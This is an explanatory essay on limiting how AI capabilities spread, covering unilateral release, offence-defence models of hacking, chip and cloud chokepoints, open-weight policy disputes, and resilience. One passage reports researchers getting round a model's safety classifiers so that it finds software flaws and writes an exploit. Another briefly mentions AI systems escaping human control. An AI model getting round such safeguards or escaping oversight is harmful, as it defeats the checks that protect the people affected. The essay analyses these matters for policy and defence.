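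All of these remedies need agents who are willing to hold back. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that whether the curse affects agents depends on how they reason. A developer that never considers why its rivals held back is still exposed to it. Obeying national law is not enough either. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, if every agent follows its own country's laws, the country with the most favourable view of the step decides for everyone.

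Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. They reply that a wider electorate might have approved, and that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. The objection matters for accountability, which often depends on whistleblowers who act against their colleagues' judgement.

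The curse also applies in reverse when any one member of a group can block a step, as permanent members of the UN Security Council can. Suppose 20 overseers could each veto the release of a model, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one. If their errors were independent, they would block 64% of safe releases. Distributed oversight therefore needs a way to settle disagreements without giving every overseer a veto.

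### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology gave almost everyone the power of mass destruction. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways), but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. People acting alone could destroy hundreds of cities, because among billions of people, hundreds would be willing to destroy one.

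Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

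Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Accountability would not stop these people even if the police caught every attacker. Bostrom estimates that halving the group would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether destroying civilisation with a future technology would take one attacker or thousands.

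He therefore considers policing that stops attacks before they happen. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI flags suspicious behaviour, and officers decide whether to intervene. At about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. He also considers global governance strong enough to compel states, because one state that refused to monitor its citizens could expose everyone else. The world would also need such governance if states themselves had strong incentives to use a destructive technology.

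Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow reform. As one safeguard, he suggests a system that can operate only if several independent parties consent. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true or that these measures would be desirable overall. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

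The argument applies less to hacking than to biology. Bostrom notes that today's cyberattacks are far less destructive than nuclear weapons, and that far more people are willing to carry them out. For hacking, p is therefore relatively high, but D is relatively low, so society can survive many successful attacks. He thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years if five semi-skilled people could, in a year, make a disease that kills billions after a single release, but that most cities might survive if the same effort produced only one small nuclear bomb.

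### Holders are neither independent nor alike

Assuming that holders act independently affects the chance of any attempt more than the expected number of attempts. Suppose 1,000 holders belong to ten groups of 100, and everyone in a group acts alike, perhaps because they follow the same leader. If each group has a 0.001 chance of acting in a given year, the chance of any attempt that year is about 1%, compared with 63% if each holder had the same 0.001 chance independently. But a group that acts makes 100 attempts at once, so the expected number is still one a year. A long quiet period would be weak evidence of safety, and defenders who could cope with one attempt might be overwhelmed by 100 at once.

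Holders' motives also differ, and most holders do not want to break into anything. The expected number of attempts is the sum of each holder's p, so adding a holder whose p is zero does not raise it. If 10,000 people have the capability but only ten would ever misuse it, each with a 10% chance in a given year, the expected number is one attempt a year instead of the ten in the table. Only those ten people then need to be held accountable, although investigators first have to find them.

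Some of those people may be impossible to deter. Suppose one holder in 100,000 will attempt misuse whatever the punishment. A group of 10,000 holders probably contains no such person, so accountability could in principle prevent almost every attempt. A group of ten million would contain about 100, and deterring everyone else would not stop them. Safety therefore depends more on lowering s and D as a capability spreads.

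Lack of motive is also less reassuring if AI lets each attacker do more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that are slow to modernise their defences, reports that software contains more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If attackers' time has been the limit, AI could multiply attacks even if the number of attackers stays the same.

### When defenders gain the capability too

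AI that finds software flaws could shift the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, in favour of either intruders or defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied how this balance changes as both sides invest more.

In their simplest model of hacking, a program has a fixed number of flaws, M. The attacker finds a of them at random and the defender finds and repairs d. The share that the defender has missed is 1 − d/M, so the attacker can expect to have

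a × (1 − d/M)

usable flaws. Suppose that M is 100 and both sides always find equally many. If each finds 10, the attacker has nine usable flaws on average, because the two sides have mostly found different ones. The number rises to 25 when each finds 50, then falls to nine when each finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. More investment therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

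Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever attackers can initially exploit gaps, defenders can eventually cover every point of attack, and full coverage defeats the attack. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship cannot surround itself with a wall of missiles, so the attacker keeps benefiting as both sides add more. Defence against disease may be similarly difficult, because defenders have no equivalent of repairing every flaw in a program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

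The hacking model has only one attacker, but diffusion adds more, which makes the defender's task harder. If 100 intruders each find a different random 3% of the flaws, together they find about 95%, by the same formula that gives the chance of at least one misuse. Almost any flaw the defender misses is then known to at least one intruder. In practice, intruders who use the same model will probably find many of the same flaws, and so will defenders who use it. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that such overlap between attacker and defender favours the defender.

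Their simplest model also leaves out new flaws, although they say that defenders would have to find flaws faster than developers introduce them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a company whose software keeps acquiring new flaws. If the company learns of flaws faster than it can repair them, the backlog grows and intruders have more ways in. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems, with AI finding flaws eight times as fast as before. In a network dominated by a few hubs, the risk score was 0.66 with repair capacity doubled, 0.83 with the connections between systems weakened by 60%, and 0.62 with both. The company is invented, but the results show why finding more flaws does not by itself make software safer.

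Other models disagree about whether defenders eventually win. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), speeding up discovery, attack and defence fourfold leaves the usual number of open flaws unchanged. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the defender can lose an initial advantage because attackers' AI can erode the benefit of defensive AI, and greater investment by the defender leaves more benefit to erode. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) allows for attackers who draw in other attackers while a flaw remains open. The expected number of exploits then stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and repair.

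The rate of deaths from conflict shows no clear long-run trend, which some writers find reassuring. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths do not measure the balance between offense and defense, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. The rate could stay level while attacks became much easier.

Direct tests of AI give mixed results. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested models on attack and repair in five software environments that were not public, so the models could not have seen the answers. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. Another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%) after a defender had blocked the original one. The intervals were not independent, so this percentage is only a rough guide to how often repairs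 fail.

A patch protects users only once they install it. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that AI will favour defenders in the long run, because they will be able to search software for flaws much more thoroughly, but that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because patches reach users slowly. This forecast is plausible for software whose makers keep releasing patches and whose users install them. A hospital that runs equipment its manufacturer no longer supports may never reach the point where more investment favours the defender, however many flaws AI finds.

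## Finding what a central authority can still control

An authority that wants to limit how many actors hold an AI capability needs a chokepoint, a point in the AI supply chain where it can block or watch many actors at once. Six possible chokepoints lie between the chip factory and the person who downloads a model.

| Chokepoint | Who can act | Whom the control misses | How long it is likely to last |
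|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment and chips | The US government and a few allies | Owners of smuggled, older or Chinese-made chips | Years, until China can make comparable chips in quantity |
| Large data centres and cloud accounts | Cloud companies and their governments | Small customers, false names, private machines | Years for large training runs, but already weak against misuse |
| Training runs above a compute threshold | Regulators where the developer works or sells | Developers who need less compute | A few years at most for each threshold |
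| Hosted access to closed models | The developer and its government | Users of other models | Until an open-weight model catches up |
| Release of weights | The developer and its government | Foreign developers, thieves | Until publication |
| Sites that distribute weights | The sites' owners | Anyone who already has a copy | Hours or days |

### Chips and the machines that make them

Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to sell one to China. The United States controls exports of the chips themselves through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its rules extend to foreign factories that use American technology. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*,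 these factories need a BIS licence before they ship chips to certain listed companies.

BIS can see who buys chips from a seller that follows the rules, and it can refuse the sale. It has become less strict about older chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended its presumption against licensing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, and BIS now judges each application separately. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in November. He said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, and were probably many years behind.

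The control misses many chips that change hands abroad. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is. But BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce parts of a newer set of rules, and a year later it had to issue guidance clarifying that the 2023 requirement still applied, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. In the meantime, hundreds of thousands of advanced chips reached Chinese-owned firms outside China, according to industry sources cited in BeInCrypto's *U.S. AI Chip Export Clampdown Likely to Pressure Nvidia and AMD Shares*. The guidance does not recover those chips, and The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* reports that existing data centres can keep running and that experts still worry about front companies.

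How long the control lasts depends on China's own chipmaking. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times expect that further American restrictions will only speed up China's self-sufficiency.

Chip controls probably limit how much Chinese developers can train and how many customers they can serve, but they have not stopped those developers from publishing models a few months behind the best closed ones. In Toner's terms, the controls suit a frontier target better than a fixed-capability target. Once any developer has published a model's weights, an intruder needs only enough chips to run it.

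### Data centres and cloud accounts

BIS (2026) issued a rule in mid-November to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts chip sales to outside data centres located in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for sales to five more countries. These are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies that file reports, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027, after a 90-day delay reported in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

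Cloud companies monitor customers for the government in such a scheme. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* describes the January rule on the H200, which requires exporters to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places, and to check who their customers are. A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but usually not what the customer is computing.

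That is enough to notice a large training run, which ties up thousands of chips for weeks, but it is a poor way to notice an intruder. Each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on AISI's simulated networks cost about $42, and a bill of that size looks like any other small customer's. Stricter identity checks would still help investigators after an attack, since an intruder would have to steal or invent an identity that passes them.

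### Training runs above a threshold

Regulators can also ask developers to report any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute. A common estimate of the operations in such a run is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run keeps 10,000 chips busy for about five weeks.

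This run would just exceed the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and then assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt the developer from these duties. In the United States, President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

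A compute threshold is easy to administer because a developer can estimate C before training starts, even though nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But a fixed capability takes less compute each year. If the requirement halves every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cited for image recognition, a capability that first takes 10^26 operations will take less than 10^25 after two and a half years. Distillation could shorten this period considerably. The regulator can lower the threshold to keep up, but then it has to supervise more and more small developers, most of whom do nothing dangerous. Compute thresholds therefore work reasonably well for finding the leading developers but poorly for finding everyone who has a given capability.

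### Training over many small sites

Thresholds and inspections are easier to enforce if training needs one enormous building, as ordinary training more or less does. Thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then combine their adjustments to the model after every step, often within seconds, so they need very fast connections.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that loosens this requirement. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for 500 steps before the groups combine their changes. In the researchers' tests with eight groups, the method worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication. The company Prime Intellect later used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion parameters at sites on three continents.

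A model near the frontier is much harder to train this way. If the groups had to exchange 1.4 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3's weights, each transfer would take about three hours at one gigabit per second. At ten seconds per training step, the 500 steps between exchanges would take only 83 minutes, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting. At ten gigabits per second the transfer would take a tolerable 19 minutes, and compressing the changes would shorten it further. Medium-sized data centres with good connections could plausibly cooperate like this, but home computers could not. Each site would also need enough memory to train a full copy, or the sites would have to divide the model between them and exchange data far more often.

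A developer who spreads a training run across 100 sites with 100 chips each still has to obtain 10,000 chips, and records of sales and rentals could reveal them. But an inspector who looks for big buildings and huge electricity bills would miss the run, and a regulator with a compute threshold would have to trust the developer to report the total.

Running a large model also requires specialised hardware, so most users depend on companies that rent out data-centre chips or run the model for them. Anyone can store the weights on a cheap disk, but producing each token requires reading a large part of them, and a disk is hundreds of times slower than the memory on such a chip.

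This leaves an authority with some control even after publication. It could require those companies to identify customers, keep records and cut off anyone caught attacking others. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, similarly argues that the firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act. These requirements would not reach intruders who own their chips or use a lax provider abroad, and they will become less effective as smaller models catch up.

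### The order that shut off two closed models

A developer has the most control over a closed model, because every request passes through the developer's computers. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could use that control quickly but crudely.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) to block dangerous hacking tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

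After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners who worked for Anthropic in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company would comply, but that a narrow way round one safeguard did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

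The legal basis was new. BIS had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick applied the order to every foreigner in the world by relying on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence that normally covers particular countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked that power. Whether the government used its power legitimately is a separate question from whether the control worked.

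On 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. After two weeks of talks, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a short list of government-approved partners.

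Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for their research.

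The case is mixed evidence for central control. One letter made a model unavailable worldwide within hours, faster than any other chokepoint works, and the order led to a specific repair. But when Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, it found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though other companies could easily check it. If the result is right, people who lost access to Fable 5 could still use other models to do what had alarmed the government.

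### What remains after publication

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the letter would have achieved very little, because the company could not have switched off other people's copies.

Sites that distribute weights are the last point at which an authority can intervene. Hugging Face can remove a model, require users to log in or record which accounts download it. An American order to do so would not bind ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China, and users can copy weights directly from one another. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them, and Meta's requests to take copies down did not undo the leak. Removing a model from the main sites may still deter casual users, and it delays the model's spread by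 a few hours or days if the sites' owners act before many people notice it.

American export law has mostly not restricted published model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the January 2025 rule controlled the weights of certain closed models but excluded any that developers had published. An essay in Just Security argues that extending the controls to published weights would require developers to check every user's identity, which would end open access without addressing domestic misuse.

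Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Those that remain are:

- **Unpublished weights.** A government can require a licence before a developer sends the weights of a closed model abroad.
- **Computing power.** Controls on chips and rented data centres can slow the training of the next model.
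- **Hosted services.** A government can restrict companies that run models for others, provided its law treats remote access as an export.

All three depend on companies within the government's reach, so none affects a person in another country who has already downloaded the weights and has the machines to run them.

### The dispute of July 2026

Release is thus the last point at which anyone can prevent a capability from spreading, and in July 2026 the American AI industry argued over who should control releases. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. On 24 July, more than 200 companies, investors and other organisations responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights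 and American AI Leadership* (2026).

The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, universities and small companies use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They admit that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in models they can inspect. They add that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories want the law to address unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation in general, which developers also use for legitimate purposes.

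Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had been accused of wanting a ban. In a reply on Anthropic's website he wrote that the company had never advocated one, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, he argued, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. It could do this with a model it never publishes. Misuse by others is his second concern. He asks for three measures:

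- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass through safety tests before release.

The letter is weakest where it generalises from software to all dangerous capabilities. Amodei replies that broad access might help attackers more than defenders, and that nobody should assume the answer before testing. In biology, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, whereas vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. Tech Policy Press adds that even if a ban is a terrible idea, that doesn't justify exempting open-weight models from rules that reduce risk. Defenders also don't strictly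 need public weights, since Anthropic gave them Mythos 5 without publishing it.

The signatories could best answer by pointing to the June order. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost access overnight because of a decision they had no part in, and those left off the list on 26 June had to wait longer. A hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model does not face that risk. Trusted-access programmes also tend to start with large American organisations, while many of the weakest targets are small or outside the United States.

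Amodei's proposals also face objections. Contributors to Lawfare call it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead, and Truth on the Market argues for abandoning export controls that miss their aims at considerable cost. The short lag of Chinese models partly supports these objections, although nobody knows how short it would be if Chinese developers could buy every chip they wanted. Distillation is hard to police because a developer collecting answers can look like an ordinary heavy user, especially if it spreads its questions over many accounts. Even a successful crackdown would probably gain only months.

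Mandatory testing is effective only if the authority can block models that fail. Open-weight models are more likely to fail because users can remove their safeguards, so a testing rule could in effect ban the most capable ones. Amodei thinks the test results should determine whether such a ban is justified, and mentions research into training methods that might make open-weight models safer. Relying on the tests seems right for models with serious biological capabilities. For hacking, where an attack does limited damage and defenders use the same models, the authority would also have to consider how blocking a model would hurt defenders.

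Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, so action against distillation protects its product, and chip controls hold back some of its competitors. Large companies can also afford tests more easily than small ones, though Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Among the signatories, Nvidia and AMD sell chips, while Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent them out. Hundreds of smaller signatories build products on models that cost them less if the weights are free, and Andreessen Horowitz and other investors own shares in such firms. OpenAI and Google also signed the letter, even though they make most of their AI revenue from closed models. They may have done so because they publish some weights too and did not want restrictions on them.

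The two documents agree on more than the dispute around them suggests. Both reject a ban, accept that nobody can recall published weights, and favour targeted action against unlawful copying. They differ mainly over who has to prove what. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harm, while Amodei wants evidence before release, when it can still change the decision.

### Tiered release or a ban

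Tiered release is an attempt to get that evidence without closing models permanently. The Centre for Future Generations proposes that developers open up a model in stages, depending on a rigorous assessment of its risks. A developer might first let outside experts test the model, then sell hosted access, and publish the weights only if the tests and early use turn up nothing too dangerous. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the same researchers, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, combine tiered release with better technical safeguards and preparation by society.

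The first stages are reversible, so they are a good time to look for mistakes. Moonshot followed part of this pattern with Kimi K3.1 Pro, selling access for 12 days and weakening the model's ability to write exploits before it published the weights. Twelve days is very little time for outside testing, and only a Chinese authority could have required a longer wait. Hosted access is a safer intermediate stage than giving the weights to selected researchers, because one dishonest recipient can release the weights to everybody, as LLaMA's leak showed.

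A ban would be simpler to explain and, if every state enforced it, much more effective. In theory, it would also solve the unilateralist's curse among developers. But a ban in one country mostly changes whose models people use. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would not remove them from the internet. An article in Just Security predicts that shutting down American open-weight development would steer universities, startups and foreign governments towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress.

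The case for a ban is strongest when it targets a particular capability rather than open weights in general. If tests showed that a model could help a novice make a pandemic virus, even a delay of a few months in one country could be worthwhile, because a single success might kill millions. The same delay would be harder to justify for a model that only modestly improved hacking.

### Oversight of the frontier

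A government can still oversee new AI capabilities even when old ones are hard to control. Very few organisations can train a frontier model, and most governments, universities and startups never will, as Just Security notes. The leading developers use huge data centres, buy chips from a handful of suppliers and have known addresses. In June 2026, the US government affected the release of new models by both Anthropic and OpenAI within three weeks, even though its executive order of 2 June set up only voluntary cooperation.

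Central oversight of a new capability is practical until an open-weight model catches up. During that time, an authority can question the first developers, test their model and insist on safeguards. Each new advance starts another such period, which supports permanent oversight of the frontier. That oversight would not cover older capabilities that open-weight models have since matched.

But a government can oversee only developers within its jurisdiction. Amodei's worst case is a model that an authoritarian state trains in secret for its own army and police. American or European regulators could not test such a model, and would probably not know it existed.

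### Why testing would have to be global

Amodei writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights in one country, people everywhere can download them, so a state that tests its own developers strictly is still exposed to models from states that don't.

Foreign testers can examine a Chinese open-weight model without Beijing's help, as AISI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But they can normally test a model properly only after its weights are public. By then, they can warn defenders about a bad result but can't stop the release. Testing before release requires the developer to cooperate, either voluntarily or because its own government compels it. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China against biological weapons is possible, because an engineered pandemic would threaten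 China too.

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials welcomed the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical apart from President Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence".

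The channel could be useful in a crisis. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts a CNN report that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship that spring because an AI chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. A senior analyst spotted the mistake at the last moment. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what either side would have to tell the other. Huxiu adds that the American trade representative had kept chip controls off the agenda.

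Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, Euronews, 2026). Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. Xiong's account, from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions no such agreement.

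None of these announcements creates a common test, sets rules for when a developer may publish weights, or gives one country the right to check the other's models. A promise about military decisions would not affect Moonshot's next release. The dialogue could eventually lead to shared tests for biological capabilities, where the two countries' interests are closest. Until then, each developer and its government will set the terms for releasing new open-weight models.

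## Using the time before a capability becomes common

Accountability won't stop some people from misusing AI, because nobody can identify them or because punishment doesn't deter them. Controls on release only delay them, since open-weight models have matched closed ones in hacking after about four to seven months. Defenders can use those months to repair their systems, which protects them even against attackers they can't identify. The delay's value therefore depends on how long the repairs take.

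### Nonproliferation, adaptation and resilience

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states, much as they do with enriched uranium. Its version of this policy, called nonproliferation, consists of compute security, information security and safeguards.

Compute security means knowing where every advanced AI chip is. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, and officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also estimate their location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and switch off in the wrong country.

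Information security protects model weights and research ideas from theft. Hendrycks and colleagues would defend both against terrorists and disloyal staff, but not against the most capable states. Keeping those states out could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

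Safeguards make it harder to misuse a model that a developer hosts. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and filters its inputs and outputs. It also checks who its customers are, so that a virologist with a legitimate need can still get help.

Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders. They argue that AI favours attackers in biology and critical infrastructure. A virus copies itself while researchers look for a cure. Power and water companies sometimes go years or even decades without fixing security flaws in their software, because the system must run without interruption or the software's maker has gone out of business.

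Toner shares the fear of a catastrophic attack but thinks permanent restriction is the wrong goal, since a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. She proposes that governments treat the delay as an adaptation buffer, the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. They can lengthen this buffer through limited restrictions, for example when developers keep new frontier models private for a while, and through earlier forecasts. Developers can run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a bioweapon, and warn defenders before the help becomes serious.

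The buffer can be longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models because defenders can start work before any model has the capability.

Toner acknowledges that this may not be enough. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive at once, along with economic and political upheaval. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Companies that run critical infrastructure may find their security too hard to overhaul in time. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

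In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", object to what they call extraordinary government interventions. An intervention is extraordinary if it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or uses emergency powers to bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification should be. The June order that led Anthropic to shut off two models had all three.

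Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. A government that wanted lasting restrictions would therefore have to keep adding to them, with licences for releases, limits on open-weight models and perhaps limits on researchers' movements. They point to encryption software, which the US government once tried to control with export rules and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid most of these efforts, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

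Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, and their main precedent is the defence against computer worms. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and got better at issuing fixes, all without anyone restricting access to the internet. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and defenders have gained most from them because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years were painful, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

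They also concede that resilience requires more from government than nonproliferation does. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to work together, and somebody has to get advice and tools to schools, hospitals and small towns. The US government has a poor record at this kind of work. A president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies, which helps explain why restrictions are so tempting.

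Money is another obstacle. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that everyone shares the benefits of resilience, so each organisation invests too little in it. It also raises the objection that talk of resilience passes responsibility to the people who have to adjust. A hospital that needs better security because a developer published a dangerous model has to pay for that security, even though it had no part in the decision to publish.

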